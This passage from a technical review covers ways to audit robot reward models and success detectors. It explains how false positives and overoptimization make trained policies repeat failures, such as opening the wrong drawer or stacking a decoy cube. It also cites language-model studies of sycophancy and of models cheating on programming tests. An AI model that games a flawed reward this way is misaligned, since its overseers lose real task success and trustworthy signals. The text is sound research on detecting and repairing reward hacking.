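A verdict can also depend on the instruction's wording. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, rescored recorded rollouts under several instructions with the same meaning. In one example, the robot had to put a radish in a pink bowl. The same rollout scored 1 under one wording and 5 under another, though the instructions differed only in their opening words, "Pick radish, then" or "After picking radish".

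The team counted how many rollouts received a failing score (1 or 2) under one wording and a passing score (4 or 5) under another. When the rewording only replaced words with synonyms, this happened to 3.4% of rollouts with either RoboReward model. When it turned an action into a description of the result, or the reverse, the share was 8.6% for the 4B model, 11.4% for the 8B model, and 61% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a general-purpose VLM. About seven wordings per rollout were enough to find most of the contradictions.

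Consistency doesn't guarantee correctness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the most consistent general-purpose models, but its scores were off by about one level on average. Still, consistency seems to provide information that average error does not. Claude and Gemini had the same average error on the reworded instructions, 0.97, but when each tried to pick the best of 20 recorded rollouts, Claude's choices fell 0.58 levels short of the best available and Gemini's fell 1.33 short. Jeung and colleagues did not train policies on these rewards.

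If a success detector gives the same rollout contradictory scores when the instruction is reworded, training with several wordings could give the policy conflicting signals. Training with one fixed instruction avoids that conflict, but the rewards may be consistently wrong for that wording. An audit should therefore use the exact instructions planned for training and be repeated if they are later reworded.

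### Why false positives usually do more harm

The training algorithm in *GroundedDream* shows how a single false positive can mislead a policy. It makes eight attempts from the same starting state and gives each an advantage,

A = (R − mean of the eight rewards)/(their standard deviation).

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The reward R is 5 if the detector labels an attempt a success and 0 otherwise. If all eight attempts in a group fail and the detector labels them all failures, the rewards are equal and the algorithm discards the group. If the detector labels one of them a success, the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 1.77. The mislabeled attempt gets an advantage of 2.47 and the other seven get −0.35, so the policy learns to repeat a failure.

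If one of the eight attempts succeeds and the detector misses it, all rewards are again 0 and the algorithm discards the group. The policy loses a useful example but doesn't learn anything wrong. With a false-positive rate of 10.7% and independent errors, about 60% of the groups in which every attempt fails would contain at least one false positive. Groups in which every attempt fails make up a large share of all groups when the policy rarely succeeds.

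Systematic errors widen the difference in harm between false positives and false negatives (missed successes). Training moves a policy toward the failures that the detector accepts most often, which raises the false-positive rate. It also moves the policy away from successes that the detector misses, but this does little damage if the policy can succeed in another way that the detector recognizes. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) gives this explanation for an experiment that flipped correct rewards at controlled rates. Performance fell sharply as false positives increased, but much less as false negatives increased.

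In *RoboStep*, too, wrongly accepted steps did far more damage than wrongly rejected ones. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) reports a related result from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent did worse with a false-positive-prone reward added to its exploration bonus than with the bonus alone. The paper treats the bonus-only run as one with only false negatives, but this comparison is loose because that agent never received a misleading signal.

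Missed successes can also harm training. In the example above, the roles reverse once the policy nearly always succeeds. If all eight attempts succeed and the detector misses one, that attempt gets an advantage of −2.47 and training discourages correct behavior. *TinyV* (2025), a paper on language models, analyzes the same type of algorithm and proves, under some assumptions, that a policy improves more per step with correct rewards than with rewards that contain false negatives.

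Moving the threshold trades false positives against false negatives. Guo and colleagues accept a rollout only if the VLM's probability of answering "yes" exceeds a chosen value, so a higher value makes the detector stricter. *GroundedDream* used 500 separate rollouts to choose the threshold with the best macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to success and failure verdicts. For a policy that succeeds 10% of the time, a stricter threshold would probably be safer, as long as enough true successes still pass.

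### When the detector also ends the attempt

In many training setups, the detector checks the video repeatedly and stops the attempt the first time it detects success, so every check is another chance for a false positive. If each check had a 1% chance of a false positive and the errors were independent, an attempt with 70 checks would end falsely with probability 1 − 0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 51%. The true figure would be lower because neighboring frames look alike, which makes errors cluster. But a false-positive rate measured once per complete video can still badly understate how often attempts end falsely.

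The audit should run the detector at every point where training would run it, and record when it first reports success. The robot should then continue until the time limit, because otherwise nobody can tell whether an attempt that the detector stopped too early would have succeeded. The audit should check the timing even when the final verdict is right. In *GE-Sim 2.0*, the detector classified every real video of pouring water correctly, but its estimate of the moment of success was off by 26 frames on average.

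False verdicts can do further damage when they move the robot to the next stage of a task. Liang and colleagues' task with the corn and the lid added −2 to the reward at every step of the first stage and −1 at every step of the second, until success. A false report that the corn was in the pot therefore raised the reward by 1 for every remaining step. It also changed the instruction, so the robot got no practice at picking up the corn it had dropped. For such tasks, the audit needs a separate table for each stage.

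### Do audit scores predict the trained policy?

Chen and colleagues provide some of the most direct evidence because they tested two learned rewards on rollouts and also trained policies with them. All the training runs started from the same policy and lasted three rounds.

| Reward | Correct of 36, shorts | Correct of 36, whiteboard | Success, flat shorts | Success, crumpled shorts | Success, whiteboard |
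|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 7/12 | 4/12 | 10/20 |
| Human success labels | – | – | 7/12 | 2/12 | 11/20 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 30 | 18 | 10/12 | 5/12 | 13/20 |
| SARM2 | 33 | 30 | 12/12 | 8/12 | 18/20 |

The reward with the higher score produced the better policy on both tasks, but two rewards are too few to establish a relationship. The scores may also be for slightly different models from those used in training, since the team first adapted both rewards on about 100 labeled rollouts from its weakest policy.

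An audit of yes-or-no verdicts can find misleading rewards, but it can't show whether accurate rewards contain enough information for a policy to learn from. The human labels in the table should contain almost no false positives or missed successes, yet they produced worse policies than either learned reward. Attempts at folding crumpled shorts could last up to four minutes, and a single label at the end doesn't indicate which movements helped. Human labels gave the best policies in the much shorter tasks of Lee and colleagues.

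*GroundedDream* reports results for two video models with the same detector, so only the video model differs. On the bowl-placing task, the rewards agreed better with real outcomes in the improved video model than in the earlier version before training (a macro-F1 of 70% against 63%). Training then raised success from 42% to 88% with the improved model and to 72% with the earlier one. The model with the higher macro-F1 before training therefore also led to the higher success rate, though even the less accurate rewards helped the policy considerably.

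None of these studies measured the false-positive rates of many detectors on one initial policy and then trained a policy with each. We therefore don't know how low the rate must be for training to succeed, or whether a difference between 5% and 10% would affect the final policy. The answer probably depends on which failures the detector accepts and how easily training can make them more common.

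## Can the initial policy's rollouts predict which errors training will amplify?

An audit can show that a success detector accepts certain failures, but it can't show which of those failures training will make more common. Luo and colleagues derived a rule that predicts this and tested it on the drawer task and on a second task with cubes. The rule uses the same kind of labeled rollouts as an audit but compares average rewards instead of counting wrong verdicts.

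### Training as reweighting

Suppose the initial policy produces a rollout τ with probability π₀(τ), and the reward model gives that rollout the reward r(τ). Training with a KL penalty looks for the distribution of rollouts π that maximizes

E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π₀).

The first term is the average reward. The second contains the KL divergence, Σ π(τ) log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)), which measures how far the policy's behavior has moved from the initial policy's and is zero if the two are the same. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this difference, so a smaller β means stronger optimization.

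The best distribution multiplies each rollout's original probability by an exponential of its reward:

π_β(τ) = π₀(τ) e^{r(τ)/β} / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) rewrites the objective as β log Z − β KL(π‖π_β). Only the second part depends on π, and it is largest when π equals π_β. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists derived this form in the 2000s, and language-model researchers later rediscovered it.

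To predict the share of a whole outcome, such as wrong-object failures, one averages e^{r/β} over its rollouts. When β is large, e^{r/β} is close to 1 + r/β, and the new share of outcome c is approximately

p_β(c) ≈ p₀(c) [1 + (r̄_c − r̄)/β].

Here p₀(c) is the outcome's original share, r̄_c is its mean reward and r̄ is the mean reward of all rollouts. Under weak optimization, an outcome becomes more common if its mean reward is above r̄. A failure can therefore become more common without scoring higher than a success, as long as most other failures score low.

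The same formula holds within any subset of rollouts. When a policy can exchange an outcome only for certain others, the relevant average is the mean reward of the rollouts that outcome competes with.

### An example with three outcomes

Suppose that 20% of the initial policy's rollouts succeed and score 0.6, 5% are wrong-object failures and score 0.7, and 75% are other failures and score 0.1. Successes and wrong-object failures both score above the mean reward of 0.23, so both should increase at first.

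| | Initial share | Reward | Share at β = 0.2 | Share at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 20% | 0.6 | 58% | 35% |
| Wrong-object failure | 5% | 0.7 | 24% | 65% |
| Other failure | 75% | 0.1 | 18% | under 0.01% |

At β = 0.2, the weights e^{r/β} are 20.1 for a success, 33.1 for a wrong-object failure and 1.65 for any other failure. Multiplying them by the initial shares gives 4.02, 1.66 and 1.24, and dividing each product by their total gives the shares in the table. The share of successes nearly triples, but the share of wrong-object failures almost quintuples.

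Success peaks at about 62%, near β = 0.14. By then the other failures have nearly disappeared, so wrong-object failures can grow further only by replacing successes. Lowering β further, which optimizes more strongly, leads to overoptimization, as the learned reward keeps rising (from 0.53 at β = 0.2 to 0.66 at β = 0.05) while true success falls. Below about β = 0.036, the policy succeeds less often than it did before training.

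### Why the reward model looks accurate

The AUROC is a common measure of how well a reward model separates successes from failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5.

The AUROC is an average over the kinds of failure. If wrong-object failures make up a share λ of all failures, then

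AUROC = λ × AUROC(success vs. wrong object) + (1 − λ) × AUROC(success vs. other failure).

In the example, λ = 5/80 = 0.0625. Every wrong-object failure outranks every success, so the first AUROC is 0. Every success outranks every other failure, so the second is 1. The overall AUROC is therefore 0.9375. Because wrong-object failures are rare, even the worst possible ranking of them lowers the overall AUROC by only about 0.06.

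On the initial drawer policy's 512 rollouts, Robometer had an overall AUROC of 0.850. Luo and colleagues found that its AUROC was only 0.539, little better than chance, for distinguishing successes from wrong-object failures, but 0.914 for distinguishing successes from other failures. Only 72 of the 424 failures involved the wrong drawer, so these had little effect on the overall AUROC.

Luo and colleagues also rescored 3,584 drawer rollouts with the instruction "pick up the cup", and Robometer's average scores were below 0.02 for every outcome. But for "open the top drawer", rollouts that had opened the middle drawer scored higher on average (0.75) than failed rollouts that had opened the top one (0.60). So the scores depended on the type of task but hardly on which drawer the instruction named.

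To prevent such errors, Liang and colleagues trained Robometer to predict zero progress when a video was paired with an instruction from another task. But they drew these pairs from the whole dataset, so probably few of them show the instructed action on a neighboring object.

### The check before training

The rule leads to a check with four steps:

1. Run the initial policy on the starting conditions planned for evaluation.
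2. Label each rollout a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every rollout with the reward model.
4. Flag the reward if wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than the rollouts they compete with.

A flag predicts that training will make wrong-object failures more common. The check took between 120 and 512 rollouts in these studies, compared with 5,040 for one training run. At 48 seconds per rollout, the check would take about 1.6 to 7 hours of robot time, plus resets.

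On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other rollout, so the comparison uses the mean of all rollouts. Luo and colleagues trained policies with three learned rewards and, as a control, with the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. Changes are given in percentage points.

| Reward used in training | Mean score, wrong object | Mean score, all rollouts | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
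|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer with a cost per step | 0.70 | 0.63 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's task completion | – | – | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The check flagged all three learned rewards, and all three increased wrong-object failures. The effect was also consistent across seeds. Three more training runs each brought Robometer and the completion reward to eight runs apiece, and Robometer produced 8.3 points more wrong-object failures than the control (95% interval of about ±3.3 points).

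The third reward includes a step penalty, taken from Liang and colleagues' bowl experiment, that stops once the success detector accepts the rollout as a success. In a separate set of drawer rollouts, that detector accepted 89% of wrong-object failures and 73% of successes. It also accepted the wrong-object failures earlier, on average at step 236 of 300 versus step 295 for successes, so opening the wrong drawer ended the penalty sooner.

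The definition of a wrong-object failure excludes rollouts in which the robot opens both drawers. A broader count includes every rollout in which the robot opened the upper drawer further. Training on Robometer raised this broader rate by 15.7 points, and training on the completion reward raised it by 5.0. A laboratory worried about damage to other objects should use the broader count.

The effect was smaller for a second starting policy, which earlier training had exposed to both reward models. Robometer raised its wrong-object failures by 3.8 points, while a completion reward lowered them by 1.6. Luo and colleagues compared outcomes from the same starting conditions before and after training. Over five runs, 302 ordinary failures became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes. Most of the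 growth in wrong-object failures therefore came from low-scoring failures, as the rule predicts.

The trained policies behaved similarly on a real Franka arm in a full-size copy of the simulated scene. Over 120 trials each, the initial policy opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time, compared with 24.2% for the policies trained on Robometer and 10.0% for those trained on completion. The success rate rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with completion.

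All of this training took place in simulation, so the robot trials show that the bad behavior transfers to hardware, but they don't show that the check can predict the results of training there. When Luo and colleagues applied the check to the real videos of the initial policy, it did flag a problem. Wrong-object failures scored 0.59 on average, compared with 0.34 for successes and 0.10 for all trials.

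### Choosing the right comparison

In the second task, the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube lay nearby. Stacking the decoy counted as a wrong-object failure. The initial policy had learned from 48 demonstrations, half of which stacked the decoy, and it mostly chose a cube by its position. When the near-red decoy and the target swapped places, the policy still picked from each position at nearly the same rate.

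If the policy always picks from one position, it can't stack the target and the decoy equally often. Wrong-object stacks therefore compete with target stacks, and the check has to compare their mean scores. Robometer scored stacks from the second position higher, whichever cube was there. With a near-red decoy, stacks from the second position averaged 0.73 for the target and 0.67 for the decoy, compared with 0.55 and 0.52 from the first.

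Luo and colleagues made predictions for three placements before training:

| Placement | Mean score, decoy stacks | Mean score, target stacks | Mean score, all rollouts | Prediction | Decoy stacks before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.33 | increase | 20% → 69% |
| Target second, near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.34 | no increase | 18% → 0% |
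| Target first, near-red or blue decoy | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.30 | no increase | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were correct. In the two placements that were not flagged, training on Robometer also raised success, to 88% and 84%. The second placement only swaps the two cubes, but with that change the policy learned the right task instead of the wrong one from the same reward model.

Decoy stacks scored above the average of all rollouts in every placement. The drawer task's comparison would therefore have flagged all three placements, two of them wrongly. To choose the right comparison, a laboratory has to know how its policy picks an object, which may require an experiment such as swapping the cubes.

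### How strong is the record?

The check's predictions were correct in all nine studies across both tasks. A study consists of all the training runs with one reward from one starting policy, together with their control. The learned reward produced more wrong-object failures than the control in the five studies the check flagged, and in none of the other four. Luo and colleagues made seven of the predictions before training and the other two, for Robometer on the drawer task, afterwards.

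The nine correct predictions are weaker evidence than nine independent ones would be, because the studies overlap. Four of the five drawer studies share a starting policy, and all four stacking studies use one policy. In two of the four studies that the check didn't flag, the team had modified the reward to give wrong-object failures lower scores. The evidence that an unmodified reward is safe when the check doesn't flag it therefore comes from only two arrangements of cubes.

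Luo and colleagues used a larger set of simpler training runs to test the size of the changes as well as their direction. They froze the policy and trained only a selector, which chose one of 24 fixed noise inputs for it. The selector can make existing behaviors more or less frequent but can produce little new behavior, so the reweighting formula should fit well. The runs covered both tasks, two training algorithms and two reward models. The reward models were Robometer and LIV, an older model that compares the final image with the instruction. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of the 20 runs.

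Counting each decoy color in each stacking run separately gives 29 cases, and the formula could be applied to 26 of them. Spearman's correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree, was 0.89 between predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures and 0.79 for changes in success. The team chose β using the increase in reward that each selector actually reached, which isn't known before training, so these were not pure forecasts.

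The difference between an outcome's mean reward and the overall mean can be computed without β. In the drawer runs with Robometer, this difference correlated at 0.80 with the measured growth in wrong-object failures, while the AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures correlated at 0.10. With only five such runs, neither correlation is precise.

Some of these runs reached the second stage of the three-outcome example. In one, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 rollouts and successes fell from 12 to 4, while the mean Robometer score went up from 0.30 to 0.79.

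### Repairing a flagged reward

Luo and colleagues also used the rule to design a repair. Wrong-object failures score well because the robot visibly moves something, so the repair hides that movement from the reward model. After each simulated rollout, a program restores the saved state at each of the eight frames Robometer scores. It then returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, renders the images again and gives them to Robometer with the same instruction. In the drawer task, the new images show the upper drawer where it began, even if the robot pulled it out. The method doesn't require success labels or changes to the reward model.

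This re-rendered reward passed the check on both tasks. On the drawer task, the mean score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27, while the mean for successes fell from 0.64 to 0.61. Training then raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same as when training with the simulator's completion reward. In the flagged stacking placement, the decoy stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the Franka, the drawer policies trained on the re-rendered reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials and succeeded in 18.3%.

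Rendering the images a second time without moving anything back didn't help, so the repair works because of the reset. A simpler repair gives zero reward whenever an unnamed object moves by more than 1 mm. On the drawer task, the robot had also nudged another drawer in 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes, and training on this rule lowered successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

Comparing scores under two instructions also failed. The score for "open the middle drawer" minus the score for "open the top drawer" ranked most wrong-object failures above successes, because Robometer often scored a correct rollout higher under the wrong instruction. A small success classifier trained on 384 labeled simulator rollouts worked. Training with it from the second starting policy raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures, but the classifier needed labels that a general-purpose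 reward model is supposed to make unnecessary.

The re-rendered reward requires a simulator that can restore and edit a scene, so it can't be used to train directly on a robot. It also removes only errors that involve objects the instruction doesn't name. It would not correct the top scores for dropped corn in Liang and colleagues' experiment, because the instruction names both the corn and the pot. Tasks in which the robot has to move an obstacle first could also be a problem, since the reset would put the obstacle back.

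### What the check can miss

The check can miss errors that only rarely score high, because it compares means, while strong optimization favors the highest individual scores. Suppose, in the three-outcome example, that a tenth of the wrong-object failures score 0.9 and the rest score 0.1. Their mean is 0.18, below the overall mean of 0.20, so the check doesn't flag them. Yet the share of wrong-object failures grows from 5% to 9% at β = 0.2, and to 91% at β = 0.05.

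Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the same comparison of means to predict when training makes a language model agree with a user's false belief. They warn that a few extreme scores can reverse the prediction under strong optimization. When they selected the highest-scoring of several answers, agreement with false beliefs rose on questions where agreeing answers had the higher mean reward and fell on questions where agreeing answers had the lower mean reward.

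A laboratory can reduce this risk without collecting more rollouts by applying the full exponential weights, at several values of β, to the rollouts it already has. But the high-scoring failures in the example make up 0.5% of rollouts, or two or three in a sample of 512, so the estimate would depend heavily on a few videos.

The check covers only the failure types that people chose to label. If the only labels had been "success" and "failure", it would have shown that failures score below average on the drawer task, and nobody would have noticed the problem with the upper drawer. Watching the highest-scoring failures before choosing the labels would probably help. Of the 16 highest-scoring rollouts from the second starting policy and the policies trained from it, 13 were wrong-object failures.

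Behaviors that never appear in the sample are harder to deal with. A behavior that occurs in 1 in 1,000 rollouts has a 60% chance of being absent from a sample of 512, but it would appear about five times in a training run of 5,040 rollouts even if it didn't become more common. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* describes an attempt to estimate such small probabilities in language models by sampling from a distribution where the behavior is more common and correcting for the difference. This is difficult because so many different texts can exploit the same flaw, and robot movements vary at least as much as texts do.

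The formula treats each starting situation separately, but one policy acts in all of them, so an update for one situation changes its behavior in others. In the third stacking placement, when training included only the near-red decoy, decoy stacks outscored target stacks and became dominant. When training also included blue decoys, the near-red stacks disappeared too, because the policy had learned a single preference for one position. Luo and colleagues predicted this correctly only by pooling the two colors, and checking the near-red rollouts separately would have given the wrong answer.

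Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied the effect in a very small language model trained on 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. Reweighting alone would have kept the wrong answers' share of accepted answers at about 13%. After training, their share was 2.5% when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer and 16% when all the problems had the same one, though the 16% figure varied widely between runs. An answer accepted on one problem but rejected on the other 63 becomes less likely overall, because all the updates change the same parameters. When the team gave each problem separate parameters, the number of problems sharing a wrong answer no longer mattered. A robot policy trained on many tasks could show the same effect, so the rollouts for the check should come from the full mix of tasks planned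 for training.

Reweighting the initial policy's rollouts can only change how often existing behaviors occur, while full training can also create new movements. For the drawer policies, Luo and colleagues reweighted the initial rollouts to match the reward gained in training, then compared the predicted changes with the measured ones. For Robometer, reweighting predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures, close to the measured 10.0 and 10.2. For the success classifier, it predicted a 33-point increase in success, but the measured increase was only 16. The predictions had the right direction for every statistically clear change, but their size could be off by a factor of two.

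Flagging an error in the initial policy's rollouts doesn't show how soon it will become a problem. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs in which language models could pass programming tests by cheating. Models that cheated more at the start did not always reach a 50% cheating rate sooner. The learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of attempts per problem all changed the timing, which also varied between runs with the same settings.

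Deng and colleagues could predict the typical timing to within about 11% after fitting a simulator to ten runs with a smaller model. On a robot, ten reference runs would usually use more resources than the run they were meant to predict.

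## What does best-of-N trajectory selection measure?

The check by Luo and colleagues compares average scores, so it can miss the occasional failure that scores high. Best-of-N selection keeps only the top-scoring of N rollouts, so it tests the reward model on those rare high scores.

### From a bank of rollouts to a curve

The test has five steps:

1. Choose several starting positions and record a bank of M rollouts from each, all with the same policy.
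2. Score every rollout with the reward model, and have a simulator or a person label its true success.
3. For N = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, find how often the top-scored rollout is a true success, averaged over all possible sets of N rollouts from one bank.
4. Average the results over the starting positions.
5. Plot them against N, next to the results of random choice and of a perfect selector, which picks a success whenever the set contains one.

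Nobody has to go through the sets one by one. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 post about language models, describes a shortcut that also lets one bank serve every N. Sort the bank from the lowest score (rank 1) to the highest (rank M). The rollout at rank i wins a set if the other N − 1 members all rank below it, which happens in C(i − 1, N − 1) of the C(M, N) possible sets. Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With yᵢ = 1 for a true success and 0 for a failure, the estimate is

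success(N) = Σ yᵢ C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(M, N).

Suppose a bank of four rollouts contains, from lowest to highest score, a failure, a success, a success and a failure. Choosing one at random succeeds half of the time. Choosing the higher-scored rollout succeeds in three of the six possible pairs, so success at N = 2 is also 50%. It falls to 25% at N = 3 and to 0% at N = 4, because the top-scored failure is chosen whenever it is in the sample. A perfect selector would reach 83% at N = 2 and 100% at N = 3 and N = 4.

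Tied scores can bias the selection, especially with a reward model such as RoboReward that has only five score levels. Sorting software often leaves tied rollouts in the order they were recorded, which would favor the later ones. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) avoids this by giving every rollout in a tied group the group's average weight.

The bank should be several times larger than the largest N. In a bank of M rollouts from one starting position, the top-scored rollout is selected in N/M of the sets, so with M = 16 and N = 8 it determines half of the estimate for that position. Twenty starting positions with 16 rollouts each make 320 rollouts. At 48 seconds per rollout, they take about 4.3 hours of robot time, plus resets. Rollouts from an earlier audit can serve as the bank only if the audit repeated its starting positions.

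Mixing different starting positions in one bank can make a reward model look better than it is. A model that only recognizes which positions are easier will still pick many successes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found a similar effect in language-model agents that repair software. A model's scores separated good repairs from bad ones with an AUROC of 0.79 across all tasks, but only 0.75 within a task.

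The perfect selector's curve also has to be calculated from separate banks, because using the average success rate can make it too high. One language model solved 27% of math problems on an average try. If all the problems were equally hard, at least one of ten tries would be correct for 96% of them. Iyengar used the success rate on each problem and estimated 61%, because the model almost never solved about a third of the problems. Similarly, if a robot can't reach the object from some positions, all its attempts from those positions will fail, and no reward model could select a successful one.

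The sets from one bank overlap heavily, so thousands of sets are not thousands of independent trials. Shah and Li treat each complete bank as one observation. If the estimates from 20 starting positions have a standard deviation of 40 points, the 95% interval around their mean is about ±18 points.

Shah and Li also warn against measuring a rollout's quality with the same scores used to select it. If scoring the same video twice gives slightly different results, luck partly determines which rollout wins, and the highest score rises with N even among equally good rollouts. True-success labels avoid this because they don't depend on the scores.

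### A yes-or-no detector

Suppose a policy succeeds in 20% of rollouts, and a success detector recognizes 90% of the successes and accepts 10% of the failures. The test picks at random among the accepted rollouts. A rollout has a probability of a = 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 of being both successful and accepted, and a probability of s = 0.18 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 of being accepted at all. Iyengar's formula for the success of the selected rollout is

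success(N) = (a/s) [1 − (1 − s)^N].

The bracketed term is the probability that the detector accepts at least one rollout, and a/s is the share of accepted rollouts that are true successes. At N = 8, the bracketed term is 0.91 and the success rate is 63%, compared with 1 − 0.8⁸ = 83% for a perfect selector. With a larger N, the detector almost always accepts at least one rollout, but the success rate can't exceed a/s = 69%.

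The formula counts a set with no accepted rollout as a failure. Picking any rollout from such a set instead raises the result at N = 1 from 18% to 20%, the same as random choice, and barely changes it at N = 8.

False positives lower this ceiling much more than missed successes do. Halving the false-positive rate to 5% would raise the ceiling from 69% to 82%, while recognizing every success would raise it only to 71%. If the policy succeeded in 5% of rollouts, the same detector's ceiling would be 32%.

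Taking a majority vote over several verdicts on each rollout doesn't necessarily help. Iyengar shows that the vote lowers the ceiling if it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than correct acceptances, which can happen when judges make the same mistakes. On one set of math problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges.

### When the highest scores are wrong

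In the three-outcome example, 20% of rollouts succeed and score 0.6, 5% are wrong-object failures and score 0.7, and the other 75% score 0.1. The selected rollout is a success if the set contains no wrong-object failure but at least one success. The probability of this is

success(N) = 0.95^N − 0.75^N.

The first term is the probability that the set has no wrong-object failure, and the second removes the sets that contain only other failures.

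| N | Yes-or-no detector | Three outcomes: success | Three outcomes: wrong object | Three outcomes: mean score | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 5% | 0.23 | 20% |
| 2 | 33% | 34% | 10% | 0.33 | 36% |
| 4 | 49% | 50% | 19% | 0.46 | 59% |
| 8 | 63% | 56% | 34% | 0.58 | 83% |
| 16 | 69% | 43% | 56% | 0.65 | 97% |
| 64 | 69% | 4% | 96% | 0.70 | nearly 100% |

Success peaks at 56% when N is 7 or 8, then collapses as N grows and nearly every set includes a wrong-object failure. The result would be the same if those failures scored 0.61 instead of 0.7, because best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores, while the exponential reweighting in the previous test also uses their size. Best-of-N selection therefore can't detect a reward that ranks rollouts correctly but scores them too closely for a policy to learn from.

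### Why one value of N is not enough

Up to N = 4, the two reward models in the table perform almost the same, and a test that stopped there would slightly favor the second. At N = 64, the first selects successes 69% of the time and the second 4%. Iyengar proves that as N grows, the success rate approaches the share of true successes among rollouts with the highest score that occurs. For RoboReward, this is the share of successes among rollouts with a score of 5. In the three-outcome example, it is zero.

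The AUROC determines only one point on the curve. With N = 2, the score matters only when the pair contains one success and one failure, and it then picks the success with a probability equal to the AUROC. For a base success rate p,

success(2) = p² + 2p(1 − p) × AUROC.

With Robometer's AUROC of 0.850 on the initial drawer policy, best-of-2 selection would raise success from 17% to about 27%, close to the 31% a perfect selector would reach. This estimate is a poor guide to N = 32, where the winner comes from the few highest-scoring rollouts. In the study by Luo and colleagues that began from the second drawer policy, Robometer's overall AUROC across the initial and trained policies was 0.813. Its AUROC was only 0.372 when successes were compared with wrong-object failures alone, so it usually scored a wrong-object failure above a success.

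The selected rollout's score doesn't show when success starts to decline either. In the table, the score rises from 0.23 to 0.70 while success first rises and then falls. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, found the same pattern with three language models on 1,319 school math problems, using 512 stored answers to each. The selected answer's score kept rising with N, while accuracy peaked and then declined.

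They also propose a cautious way to choose N in practice. For each N, the method computes a lower confidence bound on the improvement over a single sample. It then picks the N with the highest bound, or N = 1 if no bound is above zero. The bounds must hold simultaneously for all values of N, because the highest point on a noisy curve is partly due to luck. For the same reason, a robotics laboratory that reports only its best N would overstate the reward model's benefit.

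There is little evidence from robotics on how the number of candidates affects a comparison of reward models. *Predictive Long-Horizon Progress Modeling with Action-Aware Quantification* (2026) compares reward models on RoboArena, a benchmark in which each session contains rollouts from several policies. Among sessions with at least one successful rollout, the hit rate is the share in which the reward model selected a successful one. RynnValue, which predicts how far a task is from completion, had the highest hit rate with two policies but not with seven.

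| Reward model | Hit rate, 2 policies | Hit rate, 7 policies |
|---|---|---|
| RynnValue | 72.5% | 56.9% |
| Robometer | 51.2% | 62.6% |
| VLAC-CUT | 49.0% | 69.9% |

These results show that a ranking of reward models from small sets may not hold for larger ones. They are not best-of-N curves, because the rollouts come from different policies and the sessions with seven policies may involve different tasks.

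### How far selection moves the policy

The KL divergence allows a comparison between best-of-N selection and other ways of changing behavior. Replace each rollout's score with u, the share of the policy's rollouts that score lower. For a random rollout, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N, its probability density is N u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density under selection:

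KL = log N + (N − 1) E[log u] = log N − (N − 1)/N,

because the average of log u for the best of N is −1/N. The result is 1.2 at N = 8 and 3.2 at N = 64, in units called nats, which come from using natural logarithms. The divergence grows so slowly that reaching 10 nats would take an N of about 60,000.

The formula requires independent rollouts and no tied scores. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is in general only an upper bound on the true divergence, though researchers had often treated it as exact. It is nearly exact when every output is so rare that the N samples are unlikely to include duplicates. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases.

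Robot rollouts almost never repeat exactly, so tied scores are usually the bigger problem. With the yes-or-no detector above, selection can at most restrict the policy to the 26% of rollouts the detector accepts. The divergence therefore stays below −log 0.26 = 1.35 nats, however large N is. Plotting this detector's results against the formula would make the selection look much stronger than it was.

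### Choosing while the robot acts

The test so far chooses among finished rollouts. The reward model has the complete video, the true outcome of every candidate is known, and the choice doesn't affect what happens. A deployed robot can't try a task eight times and keep the best attempt, but it can choose between candidate actions or short plans before carrying one out, and that choice determines which states it reaches next.

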